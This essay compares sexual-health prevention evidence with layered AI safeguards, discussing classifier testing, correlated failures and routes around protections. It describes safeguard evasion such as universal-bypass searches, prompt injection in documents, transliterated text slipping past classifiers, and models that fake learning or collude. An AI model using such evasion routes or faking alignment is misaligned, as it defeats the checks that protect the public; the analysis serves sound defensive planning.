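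DOXYVAC had looked more encouraging a year earlier. Its interim analysis, according to aidsmap (2024), counted 36 gonorrhoea infections among vaccinated men and 54 among the others. When a second analysis gave a different result, the trial's sponsor, ANRS, set up an independent audit. ANRS (2024) reports that the first analysis had omitted a data file and so missed a number of infections, an error that randomisation does not prevent. The final analysis, which also covered a longer follow-up, counted 103 infections among vaccinated men and 122 among the others.

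### Whether to keep vaccinating

By the time the GoGoVax results came out in February 2026, the UK had been offering 4CMenB to gay and bisexual men at higher risk of gonorrhoea for six months. The UK Health Security Agency decided to continue, for reasons it set out in *National gonorrhoea vaccination programme using 4CMenB vaccine* (2026). Gonorrhoea is at record levels in England, with more than 70,000 cases in 2024. Observational studies had found 33% to 47% less gonorrhoea among vaccinated people, and models suggested that even this modest protection could have a large effect if it reached the men most likely to catch and pass on the infection.

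UKHSA also questions how far the trial's results apply to other men. According to aidsmap's *Vaccine fails to prevent gonorrhoea in Australian study* (2026), 90% of the participants had had gonorrhoea before and 60% had had more than ten partners in the previous six months. UKHSA suggests that the vaccine may work less well in people who have had the infection. It plans to monitor the programme's results. The vaccine will in any case protect recipients against meningococcal B disease.

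Seib and Grulich, who led GoGoVax, reply that the evidence does not support using the vaccine in men like those in the completed trials, and that the UK "may need to reconsider". They think the trials and the observational studies may disagree because the observational studies were wrong. In a similar case, many observational studies linked genital herpes to a higher risk of HIV, but three randomised trials found that suppressing herpes with medicine did not prevent HIV.

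The critics have the better case about men with a recent history of STIs, whom the UK programme targets. UKHSA is right that a weak vaccine can be worthwhile if enough of the right people get it. But its models started from the level of protection found in the observational studies, which the trial casts doubt on. The planned monitoring may not settle the matter, because one proposed method, comparing vaccination among people with and without gonorrhoea, is open to the same kind of bias as the earlier studies.

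UKHSA's position is stronger for people unlike the men in the trials. Seib and Grulich agree that the evidence does not yet show whether the vaccine benefits them, and trials are under way in women and in people at lower risk. The programme has continued, and in July 2026 UKHSA reported in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to an RCT of the meningococcal B vaccine* that more than 30,000 people in England had started the course. It added that the government's vaccine advisers had reviewed GoGoVax in June without recommending any change. However, Collins (2026), in *UKHSA continues to recommend 4CMenB vaccine against gonorrhea in gay men*, describes several UK doctors who preferred to wait for more data before recommending further doses.

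### What the tests of an AI classifier measure

A planner has much less evidence about how well an AI classifier works. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it published several test results for the model's safeguards. The model's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

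| Test of Fable 5's safeguards | Result | Did anyone try to evade them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | The model made no progress | No |
| Single harmful requests about cyberattacks | The model complied with none | Yes, in some tests, with 30 publicly known techniques |
| Automated attacker with 400 turns per short task | Stronger resistance than Anthropic's earlier general-release models | Yes, restarting when blocked |
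| Payments to outsiders for finding bypasses | No universal bypass in over 1,000 hours | Yes |
| Ordinary use | Classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions | Not a test of evasion |

The test on hacking tasks is the closest to a laboratory test of latex, showing that the classifiers recognise an undisguised attack much as the laboratory test shows that an intact condom blocks a virus. A safeguard that failed it would be useless, but passing it is little evidence that the classifiers would catch a user who disguises what he is doing. Anthropic ran this test in a mode that blocked requests outright. In ordinary use Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would answer them, so the target's protection also depends on how much that model helps the attacker.

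The tests that allowed evasion are more like efficacy trials, because they expose the safeguard to realistic attacks under controlled conditions. The most demanding was the search for a universal bypass, a single technique that works on a wide range of requests. Finding none in 1,000 hours is encouraging, but the true rate could still be above zero. If each hour had the same chance of a discovery and the true rate were three per 1,000 hours, testers would still find none in 1,000 hours about 5% of the time. Attackers around the world could easily spend more than 1,000 hours searching.

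The testing hours also differed in value. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief initial testing period, so an hour of its testing may be worth many hours of a less experienced tester's. Participants in a vaccine trial meet the same bacteria as people outside it, but the difficulty of a classifier test depends on the attackers' skill. The figure of over 99% for the classifier that Anthropic trained after the June bypass report is narrower still, because it applies to one known technique.

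Only the last row of the table comes from ordinary use, and it measures the burden on users, as side effects do in a vaccine trial, rather than protection. It can't be turned into a miss rate, because almost all the users a classifier interrupts may be honest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 sessions in a million are malicious and that the classifier catches 99 of them while interrupting 5% of all sessions. Only about 1 in 500 of the 50,000 interrupted sessions is then malicious. A provider that banned every user after one interruption would lose many honest customers, so providers usually have to wait for a pattern before banning someone.

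What counts as a false positive also depends on the provider's definition. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) defines it as a classifier reacting to content outside the range it is meant to cover. That range deliberately includes some legitimate research, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Under this definition, the classifier does not produce a false positive when it interrupts an honest virologist whose work falls within that range.

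The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. For the August update, it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Most of the requests that now get through are probably harmless, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results. But the 85% covers every kind of biology request, not only those that had been blocked needlessly.

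The update also gives no miss rate for the old classifier or the new one. Anthropic checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. "Generally" could mean 99% or 90% of the time, and someone making repeated attempts would get through far more often at 90%. Without both miss rates, an outsider cannot tell whether reducing interruptions also reduced protection, since a classifier that never intervened would cause no interruptions at all.

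A provider could measure part of this better than health researchers can, by randomly assigning accounts to one of two classifiers that it considers safe. Every account would keep its safeguards, just as every participant in PURPOSE 1 received a real medicine. Switching off the biology safeguards for a random group of users would be wrong, for much the same reason that nobody has run a randomised trial of condoms against HIV. The trial would give a fair comparison of how often each classifier interrupts honest users, but it would probably not show which one stops more misuse, because serious misuse is too rare.

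None of these results is equivalent to the condom review's 80%. An equivalent figure would require a count of the harmful attempts that succeed in ordinary use. The men in GoGoVax had STI tests every three months whether or not they felt ill, and fewer than one in five of the gonorrhoea infections had symptoms. Testing only men who came forward would have missed most of the cases. An AI provider that counts only the attempts its classifier blocks is in a worse position, because that count includes none of the harmful attempts that get through.

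Providers could look for misses by checking some of the conversations their classifiers let through, using slower and more thorough methods. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, so it has the data for such checks. A random sample would not be enough. In the example of a million sessions, the classifier misses one malicious session, and a random check of 10,000 of the sessions it let through would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Reviewers would need to check a much larger share of sessions from accounts that already look suspicious, then correct for this oversampling when they estimate the overall miss rate.

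## Combining barriers and checking whether they fail together

Every barrier misses something, so planners usually combine several. If two barriers fail independently, the share of harm that gets past both is the product of their miss rates, p1 and p2:

combined miss rate = p1 × p2

If a condom blocks 80% of HIV transmission and a second measure, invented for this example, blocks 70%, then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, gets through. Among the couples in the Cochrane review who never used condoms, 5.75 partners per 100 person-years caught HIV. Condoms would cut that rate to 1.15, and the second measure would cut it again to about 0.35. The second measure would prevent about 4 infections per 100 person-years on its own, but only 0.8 when added to condoms, because it can stop only the infections that condoms let through.

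The rule extends to any number of barriers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion occasions. If they always fail on the same occasions, the combined failure rate is still 10%. A planner who knows each technique's failure rate but not how the failures overlap could therefore misjudge the combined rate by a factor of a billion.

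### Two barriers, the same people

Condoms and vaccines work by unrelated mechanisms, so a torn condom and fading immunity have no effect on each other. For a couple who have both, multiplying the two failure rates gives a reasonable estimate of how often both fail. The same calculation can be badly wrong for a population, because the people who go without one barrier may also go without the other.

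If half of a population uses the condom from the example and half uses the second measure, their combined effect depends on whether the same people use both.

| Who uses the two barriers | People with neither | Harm that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The same half uses both | 50% | 53% |
| Use of one is unrelated to use of the other | 25% | 39% |
| Everyone uses exactly one | 0% | 25% |

The barriers and their uptake are the same in all three rows, so the difference in overlap alone doubles the harm between the last row and the first.

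There are reasons to expect that, in real populations, some people lack both protections. A man who refuses condoms may also object to his partner's PrEP tablets. Schooling may matter too, since better-educated families in the Swedish cancer study were more likely to vaccinate, and better-educated women in the surveys from sub-Saharan Africa were more likely to say they could ask for a condom. Figures from such different places cannot show how often one person lacks both. The Swedish registers cannot show this either, because they record vaccinations but not condom use.

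The combined use of condoms and PrEP has been measured directly. A review by Afolabi and colleagues found only one such study in West and Central Africa, which followed 632 men taking PrEP in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Togo. The men used both methods correctly in 30% of sexual encounters, PrEP alone in 22% and a condom alone in 20%. The review's text counts a further 11% as incorrect use of both methods, but its summary table lists them as incorrect use of PrEP alongside a condom.

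On both readings, lapses in the two methods coincided about as often as they would by chance. Both calculations assume that the men used neither method correctly in the remaining 17% of encounters. On the first reading, 28% of encounters had no reliable protection, compared with the 24% expected if use of one method were unrelated to use of the other. On the second, 17% had no reliable protection, compared with an expected 19%. This is encouraging, but everyone in the study had at least started PrEP. The overlap could be much larger in a population that includes men who use no prevention service.

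### What correlation does to the product rule

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two barriers that face the same attempts:

combined miss rate = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the product rule. The second adds the effect of ρ (rho), the correlation between the two barriers' failures. ρ is 0 if the barriers fail independently, 1 if they always fail together, and negative if each tends to work when the other fails. For the men in West Africa, ρ is between about −0.07 and 0.16, depending on how one interprets the 11%.

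Suppose two barriers each miss 5% of attempts. The product rule gives a combined miss rate of 0.25%. With a modest correlation of 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.4 percentage points. This raises the combined miss rate to about 1.7%, nearly seven times what the product rule gives.

The effect is far larger for better barriers:

| Miss rate of each barrier | Combined, if independent | Combined, with a correlation of 0.3 | Ratio |
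|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 32.5% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 300 |

When two barriers have the same low miss rate, the rate at which both miss is roughly that rate multiplied by ρ, the correlation between their failures. At a correlation of 0.3, adding the second barrier stops about 70% of the attempts that get past the first, however low the miss rates are. A provider that multiplied two miss rates of 0.1% would expect one failure in a million attempts, but at that correlation it could get one in about 3,300.

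### What the layers of an AI system share

Claude Fable 5 has a layer at each of the first three stages in the Swiss cheese diagram from *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025): refusal training, classifiers and monitoring after release. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data. A user who gets past the refusals of a model trained this way should get less dangerous information from it, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless sources.

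These layers can have a lot in common even though they look different. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI components may share: training data, the base model they descend from, the developer and its training methods, the surrounding tools, the way they check things, and the standard they check against. Buying the second component from another company changes the developer and perhaps the base model, but much of the training data probably stays the same, since companies train on overlapping public text.

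| Layer | What it relies on | What it may share with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | A list of dangerous subjects | The developer's definition of harm |
| Refusal training | The model's reading of a request | Definition of harm, training data, base model |
| Safety classifier | Another model's reading of a request or answer | Definition of harm, training data, often the base model |
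| Account monitoring | Behaviour over many requests | Definition of harm, and the classifier's alerts if it depends on them |
| Restricted access | Evidence of who the user is | Little, unless it switches other layers off |
| Repaired software at the target | The flaw no longer existing | Almost nothing |

Safeguards that share a definition of harm can fail together, which is easy to overlook. If a developer's rules wrongly treat some kind of request as harmless, its refusal training teaches the model to answer, its classifier lets the answer through, and its monitoring raises no alert. All three layers therefore fail together on every such request, even if each applies the rules perfectly.

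Layers can also share a weakness that isn't written into their rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, typed in Latin letters. If the classifier that checks requests fails on such text, the one that checks answers probably will too. Miss rates measured in English would then make protection in India look better than it is.

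Their book also calculates the combined effect of three layers of protection for an imaginary insurance company's assistant, using invented detection rates. When users try to override the assistant's instructions, the model refuses 60% of attempts, a check on requests catches 70%, and a check on answers catches 50%. If the three layers fail independently, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of attempts get through, the same share as for the condom and the measure combined with it.

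The result changes when the malicious instruction is in a document that the assistant reads. The model alone lets 80% of attacks through. The check on requests lowers this only to 76%, because it doesn't examine the document. Adding the check on answers lowers it to 42%. Having a separate model with no permissions read the document instead lowers it to 4.2%. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to protection, much as taking three HIV medicines does not protect a person against gonorrhoea.

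### Evidence that AI safeguards fail together

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems behave safely against seven conditions that could defeat them. The three cheapest methods train a model on feedback from people, feedback from another AI system, or the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that only pretends to have learned what its trainers wanted. The two that rely on AI feedback or a weaker supervisor are also vulnerable to a sixth, collusion between AI systems.

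Methods with different weaknesses exist, but they tend to cost more or to be unproven. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with direct changes to the patterns inside a model that represent ideas such as honesty. They judge that the two methods definitely share only one weakness. Their whole comparison rests on reasoning rather than tests, and it mostly concerns AI systems that cause harm of their own accord, not users who misuse them. It does give a plausible reason why methods might fail together, which is that developers favour methods that fit into their existing training process, so those methods share its faults.

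*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap directly. The test set contained 1,119 actions that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) might propose, such as deleting a database. A safeguard should block 560 of them. Yang compared a set of 174 fixed rules, which search the text of an action for known patterns, with AI judges, which read the action and give a verdict.

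| Pair of safeguards | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two AI judges failed together nearly five times as often as the product rule predicts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The fixed rules and the judge failed together at very close to the predicted rate. Where Yang could verify which model had answered, pairs of judges from different companies did about as badly as pairs from a single company.

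A safeguard's own miss rate also did not reliably show how much it would add to a system. When Yang added a set of cloud computing rules to the fixed rules, their miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%. But the addition did not improve a system with three AI judges, because the judges already caught every case that the new rules caught.

Safeguards fail together partly because some cases are hard for all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open-weight model and attacked each one separately. One of the seven, a separate classifier, cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The other six stopped far fewer attacks, and the same harmful requests tended to get past them. But two separate runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards also tended to succeed on the same requests. The correlation between those runs was 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded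 it. Among the six weaker safeguards, adjusting for how easily the attack succeeded on each request without safeguards removed 71% of the association between pairs. Choosing safeguards that work in different ways will not remove this kind of correlation.

AI-written software shows a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

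In a well-known experiment from 1986, 27 programmers wrote the same program separately, and many of their mistakes coincided. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. AI safeguards do a different task, so the exact figures do not carry over, but a vague definition of harm could also make a model and its classifier fail together, because both have to interpret it.

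### Testing whether two layers are independent

A provider can run one set of harmful attempts through each layer separately, with the others switched off, and count the misses that coincide. Leaving the others on would hide much of the overlap, because the second layer would never see what the first had blocked. Nogueira and colleagues compare the count with the overlap that chance alone would produce:

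expected shared misses = F1 × F2 / T

Here F1 and F2 are the numbers of attempts that each layer misses, and T is the total number of attempts. Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 attempts and refusal training misses 40. If the layers failed independently, the expected number of shared misses would be 50 × 40 / 1,000, or 2. If the provider finds 20, the layers fail together ten times as often as expected. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio and recommends measuring it again whenever a model changes.

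Before counting misses, the provider has to decide what qualifies as one. One of Yang's judges often referred doubtful actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. The lower figure is appropriate only if a reviewer is available and likely to make the right decision.

Repeating the comparison within groups of attempts of similar difficulty, language and subject also helps. If the excess of joint failures disappears within the groups, hard cases are the likely cause, and the provider may do better to work on those cases than to replace a layer. The overall ratio still determines how much harm gets through, whatever the cause.

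Tests like these can reveal a strong correlation much more easily than they can rule one out. If two layers each miss 0.1% of attacks and are independent, they should fail together once in a million attacks, and few providers will have a million realistic attacks to test them with. Yang found no detectable correlation between the fixed rules and the AI judges, but even with miss rates above 10%, 560 cases were too few to establish independence.

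Testing with a fixed set of attempts also doesn't show how a system holds up against an attacker who adapts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked their complete system as well as its parts. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through the complete system than would be expected from testing the parts separately. A provider that tests only individual layers is likely to overestimate its protection, so it should have skilled testers attack the whole system too.

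### Pairs that are likely to be independent

Layers are most likely to fail independently when they rely on different evidence. For example, disguising a request may fool a classifier, but it does not help the attacker exploit a flaw that the hospital has already repaired. Combining a classifier with such repairs is the nearest AI equivalent to combining a condom with a vaccine. Different organisations also control the two barriers, so one mistake at the AI provider does not remove both.

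Ghanem argues that fixed rules and mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified also work well alongside an AI system, because they do not inherit what a model learned from its training data. Each covers only the faults it was designed for. Human reviewers can also be independent, but not if they see the AI system's verdict first and tend to go along with it. Ghanem recommends that they reach their own verdict before seeing the system's.

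Identity checks and classifiers use different evidence, but a provider can easily undo that independence by relaxing one layer for users who have passed the other. For example, an attacker who took over an account at one of the organisations that Anthropic trusts with Mythos 5 would get past the identity check and face fewer safeguards as a result. A provider that relaxes safeguards in this way should not multiply the two layers' miss rates to estimate how often both will fail.

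### Why add a layer that is not independent?

A second layer can still be well worth adding when its failures are correlated with those of the first. In the earlier example, the second barrier cut the miss rate from 5% to 1.7%. That is well above the 0.25% given by the product rule, but it still prevents two-thirds of the remaining harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million, despite the programs' shared mistakes.

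Extra barriers also increase the number of attempts an attacker is likely to need. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker facing one barrier with a 5% miss rate would need about 14 attempts for an even chance of getting through. Adding the second, correlated barrier would raise that to about 41, while adding an independent one instead would raise it to about 277. These numbers are probably too high, because real attackers learn from their failures. Even so, each extra attempt takes time and money and gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker and close his account.

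Each layer can also block honest users by mistake. In the insurance example, two classifiers together stop 4.9% of legitimate requests. The seven-layer system that Alotaibi and Ahmed built refused 83% of harmless test requests, although separate measurements had suggested 60%. Few people would use an assistant that refuses so often, so a provider can add only a few layers and has to choose them well.

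The correlation formula can help with that choice. Suppose a provider has one classifier that misses 5% of attacks and can add one more layer. A second classifier that also misses 5%, with the correlation of 0.43 found between Yang's two judges, would bring the combined miss rate down to 2.3%. An independent layer that misses 40% would bring it down to 2%, so it is the better choice even though it misses eight times as many attacks when tested alone. But independence can't make up for a layer that catches too little. Yang's original fixed rules missed 53% of unfamiliar cases, most of which involved cloud computing. An independent layer with that miss rate would bring the combined rate down to only about 2.6%, and the provider would do better with the second classifier.

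## Counting uptake across the whole population

A combined miss rate applies only to the people, encounters or AI systems that have the barriers. The benefit of a given level of uptake depends on how the threat reaches its targets. An infection spreads to whoever an infected person happens to have sex with, whereas someone who wants to misuse AI can look for an unprotected system.

### The coverage that stops an infection

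If an infection has an R0 of 3, each case infects three other people on average when nobody is immune. Once two in every three people are immune, each case infects only one other and the infection stops growing. For the infection to decline, the immune share has to exceed 1 − 1/R0.

Coverage has to be higher than that, because no vaccine works in everyone. If E is the vaccine's efficacy, the share of people who need to receive it is:

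coverage needed = (1 − 1/R0) / E

With an R0 of 3 and an efficacy of 90%, the required coverage is 0.667 / 0.9, or 74%. With an efficacy of 60%, the formula gives 111%, so the vaccine could not stop the infection even if everyone received it. A high R0 also raises the coverage needed, and at an R0 of 10 a vaccine with 90% efficacy would have to reach everybody. HPV16, one of the two most dangerous types of HPV, has such a high R0 that most populations cannot attain the coverage needed, according to *Human papillomavirus seroprevalence in pregnant women following gender-neutral and girls-only vaccination programs*.

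The formula assumes that people mix at random, so unvaccinated people are no more likely than anyone else to have unvaccinated partners. Suppose a population with 74% coverage consists of two equal-sized groups with no sexual contact between them, one with 98% coverage and the other with 50%. Each infected person in the second group still infects about 1.65 others, so the infection spreads there even though coverage across the whole population looks high enough to stop it.

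The threshold is the level of coverage at which an infection dies out. Vaccination below that level still makes unvaccinated people less likely to meet someone infected, so some herd protection can appear well before coverage reaches 74%.

### Herd protection from the HPV vaccine

Sweden made several changes to how it offered the HPV vaccine, which let researchers compare levels of coverage. Meglic and Lei, in *Herd effect of human papillomavirus vaccination on incidence of high-grade cervical lesions* (2026), used national registers to follow 857,168 girls and women for as long as they remained unvaccinated. They counted high-grade lesions, changes in the cervix that can turn into cancer, and compared each group with the oldest, whose members had mostly had to seek out the vaccine themselves.

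| Years of birth | How Sweden offered the vaccine | Rate ratio at age 23 | Rate ratio adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–88 | To those who sought it | 1 (comparison group) | 1 (comparison group) |
| 1989–92 | At a subsidised price | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 1993–98 | Through a catch-up programme | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| 1999–2000 | At school | 0.53 | – |

Lesions were about half as common among unvaccinated women in the youngest group (ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.73). School vaccination reached more than 80% of that group, according to CIDRAP's *Analysis suggests HPV vaccine protects unvaccinated people through herd immunity*, which also gives the age-adjusted figures. There was no overall fall at lower coverage. The closest result was a ratio of 0.89 among the women born in 1989–92, which appeared only at age 33.

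The ratios above 1 are a reason for caution about the whole comparison. Vaccinating some women cannot plausibly have given other women more lesions, so something else must have differed between the groups. McDonald's *HPV vaccination in schools is protecting unvaccinated women* reproduces the Lancet's press release, which mentions sexual behaviour, screening and access to healthcare as possibilities. Whatever raised the rate by a quarter in the middle groups could also have distorted the 0.53. The few women who remain unvaccinated when coverage passes 80% may also be unusual. If they attend screening less often, for example, doctors will find fewer of their lesions. CIDRAP reports that Nicolas Wentzensen and Nicole Campos, in a commentary on the study, accept that there is a herd effect but write that its magnitude "is difficult to establish".

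Research in Cincinnati avoided the problem with screening by testing for the virus itself. HealthDay (2025) describes six studies there between 2006 and 2023, with 2,335 participants aged 13 to 26. The share who were vaccinated rose from zero to 82% over that period. Among unvaccinated participants, the share carrying either of the two most dangerous HPV types fell from 25.8% to 7.3%. Among vaccinated participants, it ended at 0.4%, so herd protection was a poor substitute for being vaccinated. Only 72 people in the last study were unvaccinated, so the 7.3% represents about five people, but the fall was still statistically significant.

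Neither the Swedish nor the Cincinnati researchers could assign people to a level of coverage. A Finnish trial came close by randomly assigning 33 communities to offer HPV vaccination to girls and boys, to girls only, or to nobody. Coverage was modest, at 45% of girls and 25% of boys according to *Evidence from Outcomes*, and slightly higher according to *Elimination of HPV-associated cancers*. In the communities that vaccinated both sexes, the share of unvaccinated young women with antibodies to HPV16, a sign of past infection, fell by 36%, with a wide confidence interval of 15% to 90%. Vaccinating only girls gave unvaccinated women much less protection.

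Vaccinating boys matters because heterosexual transmission alternates between the sexes. With an R0 of 3, one infected woman leads to three infected men and then to nine infected women. Vaccinating only girls interrupts just one of the two steps, so a vaccine with 90% efficacy would have to reach 99% of girls to stop the infection, since (1 − 1/9) / 0.9 is 0.99. If boys received it too, 74% of each sex would be enough.

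### When a misuser can choose

Suppose ten AI providers offer equally good models. Nine have safeguards that never fail, and the tenth has none. If people who want to misuse AI pick a provider at random, the safeguards prevent 90% of misuse. If they know which provider is unprotected and can use it, they all go there and the safeguards prevent no misuse.

The table compares this with a vaccine that never fails, used against an infection with an R0 of 3.

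| Share protected | People each case infects | Misuse prevented if users choose at random | Misuse prevented if users choose freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 67% | 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 90% | 0% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Once an infection is dying out, vaccinating the last tenth of the population adds relatively little. But if people who want to misuse AI can freely choose their provider, the entire benefit of safeguards comes from protecting the last tenth of providers, because until then those people can use an unprotected one.

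Real misusers fall somewhere between the last two columns. The unprotected model may be less capable, cost more to run or take skill to set up, and some people will not know that it exists. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 attackers would have succeeded with a leading model, but every leading model now blocks them. If 40 give up and 60 turn to a weaker model that works for half of them, 30 attackers succeed instead of 100.

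Some of these obstacles still hold attackers back. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers remain more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models require considerable expertise and computing power. The same article describes these obstacles shrinking, as open-weight models approach the leading ones in hacking ability and underground markets sell models whose safeguards somebody else has already bypassed. A less capable model is also enough for some tasks, and weaker models have sometimes given the same outputs as Fable 5.

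The percentage of models with safeguards is therefore a poor measure of uptake. Planners learn more from how capable the best unprotected model is and how much money and skill a misuser would need to run it.

### Thailand's rule for every brothel

STI programmes have faced a version of this problem. In Thailand in the late 1980s, a brothel that insisted on condoms could lose clients to one that did not. In 1989 officials in Ratchaburi province therefore required condoms in every brothel there. Clients could still go to the next province, so officials persuaded other provinces to join, and in August 1991 the National AIDS Committee extended the 100% Condom Programme to the whole country. By mid-1992 every province reported having the programme in place (Brown 2000, *Evaluation of the 100% Condom Programme in Thailand*).

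Enforcement relied on an existing system. The health ministry kept lists of sex establishments, and clinics asked men with an STI where they had caught it. If a man named a brothel, officials took this as evidence that it was not using condoms, and the police could impose sanctions. The government also supplied free condoms and ran blunt advertisements on television and radio. *Impact of Thailand's HIV-control programme* (Hanenberg and Rojanapithayakorn, 1994) reports that brothel owners and sex workers lost no income, because clients could not take their business elsewhere, and that neither group opposed the programme.

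Condom use in commercial sex in Thailand rose from about 14% in early 1989 to 94% in June 1993. The 14% figure comes from small local studies, and a survey of 12 provinces in June 1989 found 25%. Sex workers may have overstated their condom use, but small tests suggest that most did refuse unprotected sex. The Center for Global Development's *Preventing HIV/AIDS and Sexually Transmitted Infections in Thailand* describes one test in which men posing as clients asked 78 sex workers for sex without a condom, and 72 refused even when offered three times the usual fee.

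Government clinics recorded 199,048 new cases of five STIs among men in 1989 and 38,835 in 1993. That is a fall of 80%, although the text of the 1994 paper gives 79%. The effect on HIV was less dramatic at first:

| | June 1989 | June 1991 | June 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial sex acts with a condom | 25% | 72% | 94% |
| Brothel-based and other direct sex workers with HIV | 3.5% | 15.2% | 27.1% |
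| Acts without a condom with an infected sex worker | 2.6% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

The last row is the share of acts without a condom multiplied by the share of sex workers with HIV, which assumes the two are unrelated. Between 1989 and 1993, the share of acts without a condom fell by more than nine-tenths, but the share of sex workers with HIV rose almost eightfold. The risk to clients therefore fell by only about 40%, after first rising. A provider could see the same pattern if attempts at misuse multiplied while it extended its safeguards.

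HIV did decline later. Among army conscripts, mostly aged 21, the share with the virus peaked at about 4% in 1993 and had fallen to 0.5% by 2001.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the rule. Condom use had already reached 72% two months before the national resolution, and male STI cases fell by more than half between 1989 and 1991, when only a minority of provinces had adopted the rule. The Center for Global Development notes that the share of men visiting sex workers fell from 22% to 10% between 1990 and 1993, probably in part because the advertising frightened them. New antibiotics may have helped against gonorrhoea and chancroid, but they do not explain the 74% fall in the other three STIs, which they did not treat. The rule probably made a large contribution, but the drop in visits to sex workers could have reduced infections even without it.

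Clients also found places that the rule did not fully reach. Officials concentrated on brothels and other venues on their lists, while many bars and restaurants denied selling sex. When researchers searched Bangkok and one other province street by street, they found twice as many venues as the government had listed. Brown reports that condom use with recent clients was 99% in brothels but 73% in restaurants. During the 1990s the number of brothels fell and the number of less visible venues grew. Most clients at these venues still used condoms, so the shift weakened the programme but did not undo it.

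Sex workers' organisations object to how such programmes achieved their coverage. The Phnom Penh Post's *Power imbalance seen in condom campaign* reports an international network's complaints that similar campaigns had led police to escort women to clinics and officials to display the women's photographs. In Cambodia, which required monthly STI tests, some women paid bribes or sent others to be tested in their place, according to *Selling sex in unsafe spaces*. Compulsion can therefore make the measurements a programme relies on less accurate.

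Vannakit, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *The Intersection of Human Rights, HIV and Sex Work*, argue that the Thai programme relied on enforcement and neglected sex workers' rights. In their 2023 survey, only 1.3% of female sex workers were taking PrEP, an HIV-prevention medicine that a woman can use without her client's agreement. They link low use of HIV services to stigma, violence and the criminalisation of sex work. The rule did help women insist on condoms, however. In the survey Brown describes, about one client in ten needed persuading to use one, but fewer than one in a hundred refused outright.

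A rule that bound every AI provider would similarly help companies that fear losing customers to a laxer rival, but it would be harder to enforce than the Thai rule. Thai officials had a list of venues and could trace an infection to one of them and close it. A regulator can list the large AI providers, but a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once copies are on computers around the world. An AI user can also reach a provider in another country more easily than a Thai client could reach the next province.

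### Cheap open models and resold access

Attackers use alternatives to the protected services. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency's explanation, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), is that software for testing an organisation's defences has become widely available, and attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's models without permission.

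Resold access and open-weight models let attackers avoid different safeguards. A reseller hides its customers from the provider, which defeats identity checks and makes account bans less useful, but the requests still go to the provider's computers, where classifiers can block them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids the classifiers as well. The agency's account doesn't give figures for each route, so it cannot show how many attackers switched because safeguards on another model had blocked them.

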